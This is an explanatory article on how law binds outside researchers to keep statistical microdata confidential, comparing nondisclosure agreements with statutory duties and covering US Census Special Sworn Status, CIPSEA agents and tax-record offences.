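# Sworn status and legal accreditation: how the law binds outside researchers to confidentiality

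## Why bind researchers by law when they could sign a contract?

Governments collect detailed records about people, households and firms through censuses, business surveys and tax returns. They publish totals and averages but keep the individual records, called microdata, secret. The UN Statistical Commission's *Principles and Guidelines for Managing Statistical Confidentiality and Microdata Access* (2007) defines microdata as data about an individual person, household, business or other entity. A published table might give the average wage in a town, while the microdata behind it have one row per worker, with that worker's age, job and pay. The public body that holds the microdata and decides who may see them is called the data custodian, and is often a national statistical office.

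Researchers want individual records, or microdata, because a table covers only the question its maker had in mind. Economists can use microdata to estimate marginal effects, such as how much one more year of schooling adds to a person's pay, while a table gives only averages. Other researchers can repeat the analysis to check it. The statistical office also benefits because users find errors in the data. Researchers without access may run their own surveys, which are usually smaller and worse and give the public more forms to fill in.

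The laws under which offices collect data usually let only agency staff see individual records. A UN principle requires that individual data stay "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes", and the UN Statistical Commission's 2007 guidelines treat it as binding on any access scheme. US census law lets only sworn officers and employees examine an individual report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), a briefing for Congress. The usual justification is that people answer more candidly when their answers are kept secret. Australia's statistics bureau described an "unwritten compact" with census respondents to the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the Australian government on changing the law. According to the ALRC's *The need for statutory secrecy provisions*, the bureau held that secrecy laws support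 this compact and so protect the quality of its figures. Agencies that would be blamed for a leak have reason to stress the danger, and the UN guidelines concede that researcher access has caused little public controversy. They also warn that one well-publicised incident could damage response rates, a claim that is hard to test unless such an incident occurs.

Deleting names doesn't remove the problem, because someone can match the remaining details against another database. Firms are especially easy to recognise. Suppose three cement makers in a region sell 80, 12 and 8 million dollars' worth a year. Publishing even the total of 100 million would reveal too much, because the second firm could subtract its own 12 million and learn that its rivals sold 88 million, nearly all of it by the leader. Statistical offices therefore apply dominance rules. In one version, which the OECD's *Glossary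 of Terms* (2012) takes from a European manual, an office withholds a total if the two largest firms account for more than 85% of it. Here they account for 92%, so the office would withhold the total. An economist studying cement prices can't do the project without access to the individual firms' records.

### A signature does not open a closed record

The simplest way to bind a researcher would be a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which one party promises another to keep information secret. Companies use these agreements routinely. *Data Sharing between Public Bodies* (2014), the Law Commission's review of the law in England and Wales, explains that a private organisation may share what it holds unless some law or its own constitution prevents it. A public body, however, can act only within the powers that legislation or the common law gives it. If the statute behind a survey forbids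 disclosure to outsiders, an official who gives the data to a researcher breaks the law, even if the researcher has signed an agreement and keeps the data secret.

The office needs a statutory gateway, a provision of law that permits, on stated conditions, a disclosure the law would otherwise forbid. The Law Commission mainly considered transfers between public bodies, but research access relies on the same device. A gateway can restrict who receives the information, how much they receive, for what purpose, and whether they may pass it on. One British immigration statute also allows for rules on photocopying. Most gateways are permissive, meaning the custodian may disclose information but is not required to. This matters because the custodian bears the burden of sharing, while the benefit often goes to someone else.

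A gateway can also override other secrecy rules. Britain's Employment and Training Act 1973 stops the confidentiality section of an older statistics statute from preventing certain disclosures. Regulations under a 2006 health statute can allow disclosure despite the duty of confidence. Other gateways expressly keep existing restrictions in place, and where a gateway doesn't address them, the courts must decide which rule prevails.

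So a legislature has to act before outsiders can see closed records. But it could allow access and leave the duty of secrecy to a contract. Some offices release files in roughly this way, under a signed undertaking. A statutory duty of secrecy therefore needs a justification beyond the need to authorize access.

### Three ways to let an outsider in

One way to bind researchers by law is to treat them as staff. The secrecy clause already covers employees, so the legislature has little to add. The researcher takes the same oath as employees and faces the same penalties. The US Census Bureau swears in outside researchers on this principle. The UN Statistical Commission guidelines advise against it unless the researcher really is helping with the office's work or some other authority covers the arrangement, because the public might otherwise regard it as a sham. To use this approach for the cement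 study, an office would have to adopt the study into its own work programme and preferably publish something from it.

A legislature can instead create a status of approved researcher, for which applicants have to show genuine research credentials, a public benefit and a need for microdata. The guidelines suggest a legally binding undertaking with penalties similar to those for the office's own staff. Accreditation avoids treating outside researchers as government employees, but assessing each applicant and project takes time.

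The third option is to accredit the organisation. The state vets a university once, including its security and management, and then deals with the university rather than with each researcher. Australia's data-sharing law of 2022 works like this, and the Australian Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025) found that only government bodies and universities were eligible. A university has a reputation to lose and can discipline its staff, though a penalty that falls on the university may feel remote to the researcher using the data. Offices can also combine approaches. The UN Statistical Commission guidelines, for example, ask for signatures from both the researcher and a senior manager.

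All of these schemes need the same parts. A gateway permits the disclosure, and a duty specifies what the recipient must keep secret. A penalty backs the duty, and a fault element sets the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove before a court can impose the penalty. An accrediting body, which may be the custodian itself, decides who gets access and has the power to withdraw it.

### What a statute adds to a promise

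The table compares the two instruments in their usual form. Details differ between countries, and a well-drafted contract can narrow some of the gaps.

| | Nondisclosure agreement | Statutory duty with a criminal penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | The people and organisations that sign | Everyone in the class that the statute names |
| Who enforces it | The custodian, by suing in a civil court | A public prosecutor |
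| What the enforcer must prove | A promise and its breach, on the balance of probabilities, plus loss if the custodian wants substantial damages | Every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind |
| Sanction | Damages, or a court order to stop | A fine, prison, a criminal record |
| How long it lasts | The term in the contract | Whatever the statute provides, up to a lifetime |
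| Effect on other secrecy laws | None | Can override them if Parliament so provides |

The most important difference between a contract and a statute is probably whom each can bind. Caslon Analytics' *Secrecy guide*, from an Australian consultancy, notes that a contractual obligation binds only the parties. Equity, the branch of judge-made law that protects confidences, can restrain an outsider who knows that the information is confidential, but someone has to apply to a court. A statute can cover people who never signed anything. The ALRC's *List of Recommendations* proposed a general secrecy offence that would cover government contractors and their employees.

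The firm or household whose record leaks did not sign the researcher's contract, but a legislature can give them a claim of their own. US tax law does this by providing civil damages for unauthorised disclosure alongside the criminal penalty, according to the Congressional Research Service. US census law, according to the same briefing, keeps an individual's or a firm's census report out of court proceedings unless that person or firm consents. Two private parties could not create that protection by contract, because a researcher who had only promised secrecy would normally have to obey a court order to produce the file.

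Agencies also value certainty. Australia's corporate regulator told the ALRC that general-law duties of confidence were useful but left doubts about their scope, and another department argued that secrecy laws give people outside the public service a clear sense of personal responsibility. The ALRC agreed that statutory secrecy has a legitimate role, but complained that Australia had too many secrecy provisions and that some were unclear.

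Contracts have advantages that advocates of criminal penalties tend to overlook. The custodian controls the case and doesn't have to persuade a prosecutor to take it. The standard of proof is lower, and a careless breach counts as much as a deliberate one. Neither contracts nor criminal penalties work well across borders. According to the UN Statistical Commission guidelines, statistical offices have limited scope for retribution against researchers who live abroad, and suspending further releases is the most effective response.

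### Fault, and the three kinds of sanction

Criminal law normally requires a state of mind as well as an act. The ALRC's *Fault elements* explains the scheme in Australia's Criminal Code, which is more explicit than most. A person can be at fault through intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. Negligence means a serious failure to take care, even without awareness of the risk. Strict liability requires no fault but excuses an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, while absolute liability doesn't excuse even that. If an offence doesn't specify a fault element, the Code requires intention for conduct and recklessness for circumstances and results.

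The Australian Federal Police told the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) that it may be hard to prove intentional disclosure when, for example, a disgruntled employee leaves a USB drive in a train station, hoping that a stranger will publish its contents. The police therefore wanted the offence to cover recklessness. The ALRC kept the requirement of intention because most secrecy offences already had it.

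Secrecy offences differ in whether the prosecutor must prove harm. The ALRC first proposed a tier of offence in which the prosecutor would have to show that a disclosure was likely to harm an essential public interest, but not that the official realised this. Few of those who responded supported the proposal, and the final recommendation required the official to know of, intend or be reckless about the harm. Other offences require no proof of harm. Submissions in the ALRC's *Protecting categories of information* defended that approach for intelligence agencies, for law enforcement, and where a leak would damage confidence in a regulator and compliance with it. The last argument fits a statistical office fairly well, because most of the damage from one leaked survey form comes from how other respondents react.

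Courts impose criminal sanctions after a conviction. They can impose civil sanctions, such as damages or a money penalty, without a conviction and on a lower standard of proof. Administrative sanctions need no court, because the custodian can suspend access, withdraw accreditation or ask an employer to discipline someone. The ALRC's *Administrative duties, practices and procedures* treats administrative penalties as the proper response to inadvertent or minor disclosures by public employees. The ALRC's *Focus of the recommendations* reserves criminal sanctions for disclosures likely to harm essential public interests, and leaves the rest to administrative penalties or contractual remedies. Australia still had 875 secrecy offences in November 2023, when its government committed to removing criminal liability from around 170 of them. The Attorney-General, Dreyfus (2024), repeated that commitment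 a year later.

Under the UN Statistical Commission guidelines, a researcher who commits a breach should at least lose access, unless the breach is minor and deserves only a warning. The statistical office may also cut off the researcher's institution until it has dealt with the offender. The guidelines list suspending the whole research community for a period as another option, so that its members feel responsible for one another. This collective punishment would affect many careful researchers. It is hard to tell whether any of these penalties changes behaviour.

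### One sales figure under two regimes

In the cement example, an economist with lawful access to the file tells a seminar that the largest firm sold 80 million dollars' worth of cement last year. A trade journalist in the audience prints the figure. A big customer uses it to bargain, and the firm loses 2 million dollars in revenue.

Suppose first that a gateway let the economist in and that only a nondisclosure agreement binds her. The office can sue using the agreement and a witness from the seminar, without having to prove her state of mind. But it has little loss to put a value on, because its real injury is that cement makers may answer next year's survey less candidly. In a common-law country it might win a token sum. A contract can fix a larger amount in advance, but courts may refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the interest at stake. The cement firm has lost 2 million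 dollars but has no contract to sue on. It could claim breach of confidence, for which it would have to identify the information, show that the economist received it in confidence, and show detriment. A court order against the journalist would have helped only before publication.

Now suppose that a criminal statute binds her as well. The office refers the matter to a prosecutor, who may decline it. If the case goes ahead, the prosecutor must prove that she held the legal status that carries the duty, that the figure came from the confidential file and not from another source such as the firm's annual report, and that she disclosed it with the required state of mind. Intent is fairly easy to prove because she made the remark on purpose. If the offence has no harm element, nobody has to put a value on the harm. She faces a fine or prison, with a maximum sentence of five years under US census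 law. The conviction doesn't by itself compensate the firm, which would need a separate right to damages.

If the economist instead said nothing at the seminar but emailed a colleague a spreadsheet, forgetting that a hidden column contained the figure, the contract claim would be as strong as before and still worth little. The criminal case would be weaker, because she meant to send the spreadsheet but not to disclose the figure. Under a recklessness standard, the prosecutor would have to show that she was aware of a substantial risk that the column was still there. Most prosecutors would probably not bring the case. The office could still suspend her access that afternoon, and that may be the penalty that hurts her most, since she is halfway through a study of cement prices.

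## How does an outside researcher become sworn staff of the US Census Bureau?

The US Census Bureau lets outside researchers see its confidential records by making the researchers temporary members of its staff. They work in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), secure rooms that the Bureau runs with partner institutions, mostly on university campuses and inside Federal Reserve Banks. A researcher can't use one until the Bureau grants her Special Sworn Status. She takes an oath of secrecy, works without pay from the Bureau, and faces the same penalties for disclosure as its regular employees.

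Suppose the economist from the cement example works at an American university and wants the Bureau's records on individual cement plants. Her access starts with a statute that doesn't mention academic researchers.

### The power to swear in temporary staff

Title 13 of the U.S. Code governs the census. Section 9 binds the Secretary of Commerce, whose department contains the Bureau, along with the department's officers and employees and the local officials who check census address lists. They may use what people and firms report only for statistics, and they may not publish anything that would let a reader identify one respondent's data. They also may not "permit anyone other than the sworn officers and employees" of the department to examine individual reports. Section 9 has no exception for research, so a doctorate and a signed nondisclosure agreement do not give an economist the right to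 see a cement plant's census form.

An outside researcher can become sworn staff under section 23(c), which lets the Secretary "utilize temporary staff", including employees of government agencies and private organizations, "to assist the Bureau in performing the work authorized by this title". Each of them must first swear to observe section 9. Section 23(c) allows no other purpose, so a researcher must be helping the Bureau do its own work to qualify.

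Section 9 refers to officers and employees and section 23(c) to staff, which leaves a small gap between the two provisions. The Bureau reads them together and treats sworn temporary staff as people who may examine the records. That reading is sensible, since an oath to observe section 9 would have little point for people who could never see anything confidential.

Temporary staff are also exempt from section 22, which requires the Bureau's permanent officers and employees to be US citizens and would exclude many academics. Section 24(b) defines a temporary appointment as lasting no more than a year, or no longer than the funding for a particular census if that is longer. Research projects typically run three to five years, but the Bureau renews researchers' sworn status every fiscal year. This fits the one-year limit, although the limit may not be the reason for it.

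In an Act of January 1983, Congress gave the Secretary 180 days to publish a policy statement on section 23(c). The statement had to cover the functions for which the Bureau might appoint temporary staff, how it appointed them, and the safeguards that would ensure they complied with section 9.

### The offence, and what changed in 1976

Section 214 makes it a crime to disclose what section 9 protects. Before 1976 it did not cover sworn staff who were not employees, and the maximum penalty was a $1,000 fine and two years in prison. In October 1976 Congress passed an Act that created this new kind of staff in section 23(c) and rewrote section 214 to make them criminally liable.

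According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the Act extended the offence to staff who had sworn to observe section 9 but had not taken the oath of office. It replaced the word "employment" with "being employed (or otherwise providing services)", a phrase that fits an unpaid academic. It also raised the maximum fine to $5,000 and the maximum prison term to five years.

Before the Act, it was a crime to disclose information without written authority from the Secretary or another authorized officer, so an official could exempt a disclosure from the offence by signing a letter. Since 1976 the crime has been to make a disclosure that section 9 prohibits, even if an official has authorized it in writing. In 1994 Congress extended the offence to the local officials who check addresses.

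A prosecutor today would have to prove that the defendant is or was an employee or sworn staff member, that she published or communicated information whose disclosure section 9 prohibits, and that she obtained it through her work for the Bureau. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the disclosure did harm. Section 214 also contains no word such as "willfully" or "knowingly" that would expressly require a guilty mind. American courts usually presume that a criminal statute requires one even where Congress left it out, so a pure accident would probably not be enough for a conviction, but it is less clear what level of fault would be.

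If the economist looked up a firm's record out of curiosity and told nobody, she would violate section 9, which forbids using it for a non-statistical purpose, but not section 214, which punishes only publishing and communicating. FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), the manual for everyone who works in the centers, describes casual browsing of confidential data as illegal. The Bureau's own rules count unauthorized inspection as a data breach, so it could still suspend her.

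### Why there are two maximum fines

Section 214 sets a maximum fine of $5,000, while the Bureau tells its researchers that the maximum is $250,000. Both give a prison term of five years. A footnote in the FSRDC handbook says the fine "has been increased", but Congress did not raise it by amending section 214.

The larger figure, $250,000, comes from the general federal fines statute, section 3571 of Title 18, which sets it as the maximum for an individual convicted of a felony. A crime that carries up to five years in prison is a felony. A court may impose the higher fine even if the statute that creates the offence sets a lower one, unless that statute expressly exempts the offence from section 3571. Section 214 has no such exemption. Next to the $250,000 figure, the Bureau's secrecy form also cites the chapter of Title 18 that contains section 3571. The Congressional Research Service says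 only that it is "possible" that the higher fines apply, but it gives no reason why they wouldn't.

Section 3571 sets an alternative maximum fine of twice the victim's financial loss. If the economist's remark cost the cement firm $2 million, a court could in theory fine her up to $4 million.

### A project has to help the Bureau

Section 23(c) allows temporary staff only to assist the Bureau, so the Bureau needs to know how each researcher is assisting it. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, a page last revised in June 2026, requires every proposal to show at least one of thirteen possible benefits to the Bureau's programs, which include the population census, the economic census and the surveys between them. According to the FSRDC program's handbook, the Bureau uses sworn researchers "to further its agenda" and nobody has a right to the appointment.

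The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) include a sample timetable for a five-year study of where imported goods end up. The researchers link customs records to a survey of freight shipments, write journal papers, and draft two technical reports, one on how much the data overstate imports at ports and one on the limits of a new data product on state imports. The timetable lists a benefit number beside every task, including revising a paper for a journal's referees.

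The cement economist would need to plan the same way. "Do cement makers overcharge?" is a good question for a journal, but the answer doesn't obviously help the Bureau. She might also compare what the same plants report in the economic census and in the Annual Survey of Manufactures, which would help the Bureau judge the quality of both.

The Bureau's conditions exclude a good deal:

- Commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses. If the economist wanted to expose a price-fixing cartel so that a competition authority could act, she would have to find other data.
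- Decisions about a particular person or firm.
- Specific policy recommendations, which the Bureau expects proposals to leave out.
- Any data that reveal or imply a person's party affiliation, such as voter registration or campaign donations.
- Questions that public data could answer.

The Bureau may also reject proposals on sensitive topics or populations, and it considers whether a project would damage public trust. Both tests give it a lot of discretion. It could also reject a study of great value to the public because the study offers nothing to the census.

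The UN guidelines warned that treating researchers as staff can look like a sham, and there is some evidence for that view in how projects report their benefits. According to the FSRDC handbook, much of the final report on benefits will, for many projects, simply be the original proposal put into the past tense.

Still, a researcher who meets the Bureau's requirements does some work for it, whatever her main purpose. Each project must produce annual progress reports, at least one paper for the Bureau's working-paper series, and at least one technical report detailed enough for Census staff to repeat the work. The technical report can contain confidential figures because it stays inside the system. The Bureau also withholds the researcher's last results until she submits a certificate describing the project's benefits, and she can't return for another project without it.

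### From proposal to oath

The economist first contacts the administrator of her nearest center, who will probably ask for an outline of two or three pages and then several drafts. She submits the finished proposal through a portal that the federal statistical agencies share. At least two subject specialists review it, and other staff check policy, whether the data are available, and the risk that results could expose a respondent. The Bureau's review takes at most twelve weeks. Other bodies that supplied data may also review the proposal.

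After her project is approved, a researcher must still complete a three-phase security process to become sworn staff. The Census Bureau (2023) explained that it collects its security forms only after a positive decision on the application. First she completes paperwork and online training and provides fingerprints and a notarized document. Then she fills in an online background check on where she has lived, worked and studied, her past foreign travel, and her references. Finally she sits for an interview. The Bureau does the initial review, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background investigations for much of the federal government, does the final one. The Bureau advises applicants to allow at least three to four months for this process. Including the project review, she will probably wait six months or more between submitting her proposal and starting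 work.

The oath is on form BC-1759. The Census Bureau's *Special Sworn Status* (2012), an edition of that form, starts with the researcher's name, birthplace, citizenship and employer. She then offers her services "on a voluntary/contractor basis without compensation" and gives up, for herself and her heirs, any claim against the government for pay. In the affidavit that follows, she swears or affirms that she will not disclose information in the Bureau's records "to any person or persons either during or after appointment". An authorized Census employee or a notary witnesses her signature. If she refuses to sign, she gets no access. A division chief or contracting official at the Bureau also signs, accepting responsibility for her actions.

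Taken literally, the affidavit would stop a researcher from discussing the data even with a sworn colleague. The criminal offence is narrower, because section 214 punishes only disclosures that section 9 prohibits.

The researcher is unpaid and may well have to pay fees. The centers charge access fees that vary by location, and some agencies charge for the sworn-status application. If she wants to link her own file of named individuals to the Bureau's records, the Bureau charges at least $25,000 per dataset at 2024 rates.

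### Working under the oath

At the center, the researcher uses a terminal with no hard drive, connected to the Bureau's central servers on a network with no email or internet. The data files are never stored at the center. She may bring a phone and listen to downloaded music, but she may not stream it. She can't take out even a handwritten note. If she wants to use a result outside, Bureau staff check that it doesn't expose a respondent and then email it to her, which usually takes about six weeks. Some researchers can later work remotely if they started work in a center, their projects use no tax records and the data holders agree.

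These arrangements prevent many of the accidents that the law handles badly. In the earlier example, the economist emailed a colleague a spreadsheet with a firm's sales in a hidden column. She could not email the file from the lab, and the reviewers would have a chance to find the column before release. They would also check that the sample behind each business result contains a minimum number of firms and is not dominated by a few of them. A result based on three cement makers, one of them with 80% of sales, would almost certainly fail, so she would have to pool data from many regions.

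A researcher can remember what she sees at the terminal, so the FSRDC rules forbid her to discuss unreleased results outside a secure Census facility, even with a sworn co-author. Telling someone that a particular firm appears in the data counts as a disclosure, and so does revealing certain confidential thresholds that the reviewers use.

A researcher's sworn status covers only the approved project and the approved data. Adding a dataset or a new line of research requires new approval, and the Bureau will not expand a project more than twice. Every year, usually in October, researchers renew their status and repeat training in data stewardship, census confidentiality, tax confidentiality and cybersecurity. Everyone takes the tax course, because even researchers who don't use tax data might see some in the lab.

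When the project ends, the researcher returns her badge and the center disables her door codes. Her duty of secrecy lasts for life. Section 214 covers anyone "being or having been" a sworn staff member, so leaving doesn't end her liability. She may return for up to a year, at most twice, to answer a journal's referees.

### What the Bureau can do without a court

The handbook distinguishes between a breach of confidentiality and the early release of a result that reviewers would have cleared. If the economist shows an average at a conference before the reviewers have approved it, but they would have approved it, she has broken the rules but has not breached section 9. For a first offence, the Bureau suspends her access and normally writes to her department chair or dean. For a second, it bars her for a year from applying for new projects and writes to the head of her university. For a third,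 it suspends her sworn status and bans her from the program for life. If the disclosure was inadvertent, and especially if she reported it herself, the Bureau may decide not to send the first letter to her supervisor.

A researcher whose disclosure breaches census or tax confidentiality has her sworn status suspended immediately, even if the disclosure was unintentional. The Bureau's deputy director then decides what happens next, which can include a lifetime ban and referral to the Department of Justice. The people involved are supposed to keep her identity confidential until investigators confirm a breach, after which she can submit a statement for the record.

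Breaches can also affect other researchers, because the Bureau may close a center, temporarily or permanently, after two or more breaches there within twelve months. This gives researchers a reason to care about their colleagues' habits, though it could also give them a reason to keep quiet about a small mistake.

### Who else holds the status, and who can't

Besides researchers, the Bureau may swear in people whose employer works for it under contract or supplies it with data, and people whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate it. Contract terms the Bureau used in the 2000s required contractors' employees to complete form BC-1759 and take the oath before entering a Census site, and the form still reads as though contractors were the usual applicants. The status has also extended to health care providers. DeMaio and Beck (2009), in *The National Immunization Survey Evaluation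 Study Special Sworn Status Procedures*, ran focus groups on how the Bureau should swear in providers who took part in a study of vaccination records. The handbook, the Bureau's application page and the Congressional Research Service's briefing do not give the number of people who hold the status.

Foreign nationals are eligible under the rules in force in mid-2026. The main obstacle is the residence requirement, which applies to US citizens too. Every applicant must have lived in the United States or its territories for 36 of the past 60 months and be affiliated with a US institution, so a French economist who has spent the past three years at a university in Ohio qualifies, but an American who has just returned from three years in London does not. Non-citizens face extra processing and a longer wait. *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data*, a 2023 Federal Register notice,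 lists a separate residence-history form for them and a form for researchers to update their contact details and travel history twice a year.

Sworn researchers must keep living in the United States throughout the project and may never work on it from overseas. If a researcher takes a job abroad for three months or more, the Bureau suspends her status when she leaves, even if her American university still employs her. She can reapply when she returns. A foreign researcher who plans to change visa type must ask the center's administrator whether she would remain eligible.

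The Bureau issued its current handbook and proposal guidelines in February 2026, and neither bars foreign researchers. A month earlier it had repealed regulations on the training of "foreign participants", but these had nothing to do with sworn status. The Census Project's *Elimination of Regulations for Training Foreign Participants in Census Procedures and General Statistics* (2026) reported that they concerned an obsolete arrangement to teach census methods to foreign nationals with USAID, the American aid agency that the government had by then largely dismantled.

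## What binds researchers who use confidential data from other US agencies?

The Census Bureau's oath covers only data the Bureau holds. To learn what American cement makers own abroad, the cement economist would need data from a survey run by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. Title 13 doesn't apply to that survey, but the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) does. CIPSEA sets common secrecy rules for 16 federal statistical agencies and units, including the Census Bureau.

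### Why Congress wrote a common rule

Before 2002, the legal protection for people and firms that supplied statistical information depended on which agency collected it. Congress's findings, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, refer to "varying degrees of legal protection." The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates federal statistics, tried to even this out in 1997 by ordering 12 agencies to follow one confidentiality policy. An OMB order can't create a crime, but CIPSEA, which Congress passed in 2002 as part of the E-Government Act, put the policy into statute and added a felony penalty. The "statistical efficiency" in its name refers to a separate part that lets the Census Bureau, BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics share business data.

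Congress also asserted that declining trust in agencies' pledges was making statistics less accurate and less complete. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) notes that response rates to federal surveys have fallen since 2002. That trend doesn't show that the Act reversed the problem, though response rates might have fallen further without it.

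Congress re-enacted and expanded CIPSEA in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act), which became law in January 2019. The new version sets out four duties for statistical agencies, one of which is to keep respondents' answers confidential and use them only for statistics.

### What counts as a statistical purpose

CIPSEA defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. Work on methods and systems that support this also counts. The cement economist has a statistical purpose if she estimates how prices vary with the number of rival firms across forty regions, but not if she sets out to show that one firm overcharges.

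An agency that collected data under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes can't release them in identifiable form for any other use without the respondent's consent. The copy of the 2002 Act in the Obama White House archives defines "identifiable form" as any representation that would let someone reasonably infer the respondent's identity, directly or indirectly. A table without names can meet that definition, as the total for three cement makers did in the earlier example.

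### Becoming an agent

Only an agency's officers, employees and agents may use the data. An agent is an outsider the agency has formally designated. The definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *44 U.S.C. § 3561*, covers employees of private organisations, university researchers, consultants, contractors and people working for other government bodies. The official text at GovInfo requires an outside researcher to work "under the control of an officer or employee" of the agency and to agree in writing to obey every law that affects the information.

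Unlike Title 13, CIPSEA doesn't require outside researchers to help the agency do its own work. Their work only has to be statistical, though some agencies, including BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, ask that the research benefit them anyway. The word "control" in the definition is awkward, since a professor who designs her own study at her own university isn't under a civil servant's control in the ordinary sense. In practice, the agency controls the data, where she works and which results she may take away.

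### An offence that requires knowledge of the law

Under section 3572(f) of Title 44, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant was an officer, employee or agent of the agency, had taken the oath of office or sworn to observe the Act's limits, and got the information through that position. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant wilfully disclosed it to someone not entitled to it, knowing that the Act prohibited disclosure of that specific information. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of $250,000, or both.

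Ignorance of the law is normally no defence, but for this crime prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the disclosure was prohibited. The economist would probably not be guilty if she honestly but wrongly believed that the agency had cleared a figure for release, and neither would the researcher who forgot the hidden column in her spreadsheet. But the offence covers disclosure to another agency as well as to a person, so an economist who found signs of a cartel and sent the firms' records to the Justice Department could commit a felony.

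The wording leaves some gaps:

- An agent only has to agree in writing to obey the law, but the offence applies to people who have sworn. An agency that collects a signature and skips the oath might not be able to have its agent prosecuted.
- Unlike section 214 of Title 13, CIPSEA doesn't expressly cover people who have left. It refers to a person "being" an agent. A court could read that as describing the moment when she obtained the data, which would cover later disclosures too, but Congress could have been clearer.
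- Like section 214, section 3572(f) doesn't punish mere browsing.

### What the 2024 regulation added

CIPSEA left agencies much freedom in choosing and supervising agents. In October 2024, OMB issued *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), which narrowed that freedom. Statisticians call it the Trust Regulation, and it took effect on December 10, 2024.

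The head of each statistical agency must now have a written set of standards for designating agents. The standards must define what each agent may see and ensure that the agent knows the legal requirements and has agreed to them. Each agency must also tell its agents about the criminal penalty. This should make prosecutions a little easier, because an agent who was warned will find it harder to claim she didn't know the disclosure was illegal.

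Agencies must also log who opened confidential data and when, including data that someone else hosts for them. If an unauthorised person gains access to the data, the agency must notify the Chief Statistician, who coordinates the statistical system from OMB. The agency and its parent department must also send a written report within 30 days on how they fixed the problem. The regulation also binds the politicians above the agency, so a cabinet secretary has no right to see individual records unless the head of the statistical agency has designated her as an agent.

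The regulation is still in force. In September 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations listed all nine of its sections, under the heading *Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*. On August 19, 2026, however, the Commerce Department, which contains both the Census Bureau and BEA, replaced its scientific-integrity policy. Platypus Economics' *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics*, a sharply critical newsletter article, compared the two texts and found that the old policy mentioned "political interference" four times and the new one doesn't mention it at all. A department's internal directive can't repeal an OMB regulation, so the rules on agents and access logs remain in force, but OMB could repeal them through another rulemaking. Nobody has yet tested how well agencies comply, and inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, can't begin the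 required reviews until December 10, 2026.

### One application, many approvals

Researchers once had to learn a separate application procedure for each agency. The Evidence Act called for a common one, and in December 2022 the 16 agencies opened a single portal for this standard application process. Nextgov's *16 Agencies Create One Confidential Data Process to Rule Them All* (2023) reported that the work took three years and covered more than 1,300 datasets.

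The time limit for review depends on who has to approve the request. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, explains the rules in *How long does it take to review an application?*

| Who must approve | Time limit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One participating agency | 12 weeks | The national census of ferry operators, which the Bureau of Transportation Statistics controls |
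| Two or more participating agencies | 24 weeks | BEA's survey of American investment abroad combined with the Census Bureau's import records |
| Any body outside the scheme | None | South Carolina's records of food and cash assistance |

The 12 to 24 weeks that the Congressional Research Service gives as the expected duration are upper limits on the agencies' review, and agencies often finish sooner. A researcher can still wait much longer than 24 weeks. According to the NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026), the time she takes to respond to a request for changes doesn't count towards the limit, and agencies can ask for extensions. Work after approval doesn't count either, and it may include a background investigation, security training and a licence. If the cement economist combined BEA's survey with Census records, a full 24-week review followed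 by the three to four months that the Census Bureau advises allowing for its security process would take about nine months.

According to CDC's *Application Process*, the National Center for Health Statistics, which has its own data centers, typically takes four weeks to approve an amendment and 8 to 12 weeks for a complex one.

The portal standardised the form and the review criteria, but the agencies kept their own conditions. BEA, the Energy Information Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the IRS's statistics division and the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service all require US citizenship. So the French economist at a university in Ohio, who can obtain sworn status at the Census Bureau, can't use BEA's survey. Maximum project lengths range from 36 months at several agencies to 72 at the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

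Location also makes it harder to combine data. The Energy Information Administration provides access at its building in Washington, while the Census Bureau keeps its records in its research data centers. A researcher who wants both has to ask the agencies whether they can put the data in one place, and NSF advises in its guide to ask before applying.

The process does make the agencies' decisions more visible. The portal publishes the title, abstract and researchers' names for each approved project. For each refusal, it lists the datasets requested and the review criteria the proposal failed to meet, so outsiders can check whether an agency keeps refusing proposals on the same ground.

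### Tax records carry extra duties

Many of the Census Bureau's business files contain information from tax returns. One is the Longitudinal Business Database, which follows American businesses over time. Section 6103(j) of Title 26, the tax code, lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share tax return information with the Bureau only for structuring the census and for related statistical work. A project that uses one of these files therefore needs approval from both agencies.

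Wilful disclosure is a felony under section 7213. Counsel Stack's *26 U.S.C. § 7213* covers federal officers and employees, certain contractors, and people who formerly held those positions. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both, plus the costs of prosecution. As with section 214, the fine may rise to $250,000 under the general federal fines statute. Prosecutors have used section 7213 against a tax contractor who leaked returns.

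Section 7213 doesn't mention unpaid academics. The Census Bureau's training and sanctions on tax confidentiality suggest that it counts its sworn researchers as employees under that section, but a defendant could contest that.

Section 7213A of the tax code also makes it a crime to wilfully inspect a return without authority, even if the person never tells anyone what it contained. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a $1,000 fine. So the economist could go to prison if the record she browsed came from a tax return.

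*Improper Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, a Commerce Department warning notice archived in 2013, gave a combined maximum penalty of 11 years in prison and $600,000 in fines. It didn't itemise these totals, but they fit five years each for the census and tax disclosure offences and one for browsing, with fines of $250,000, $250,000 and $100,000 under the general statute.

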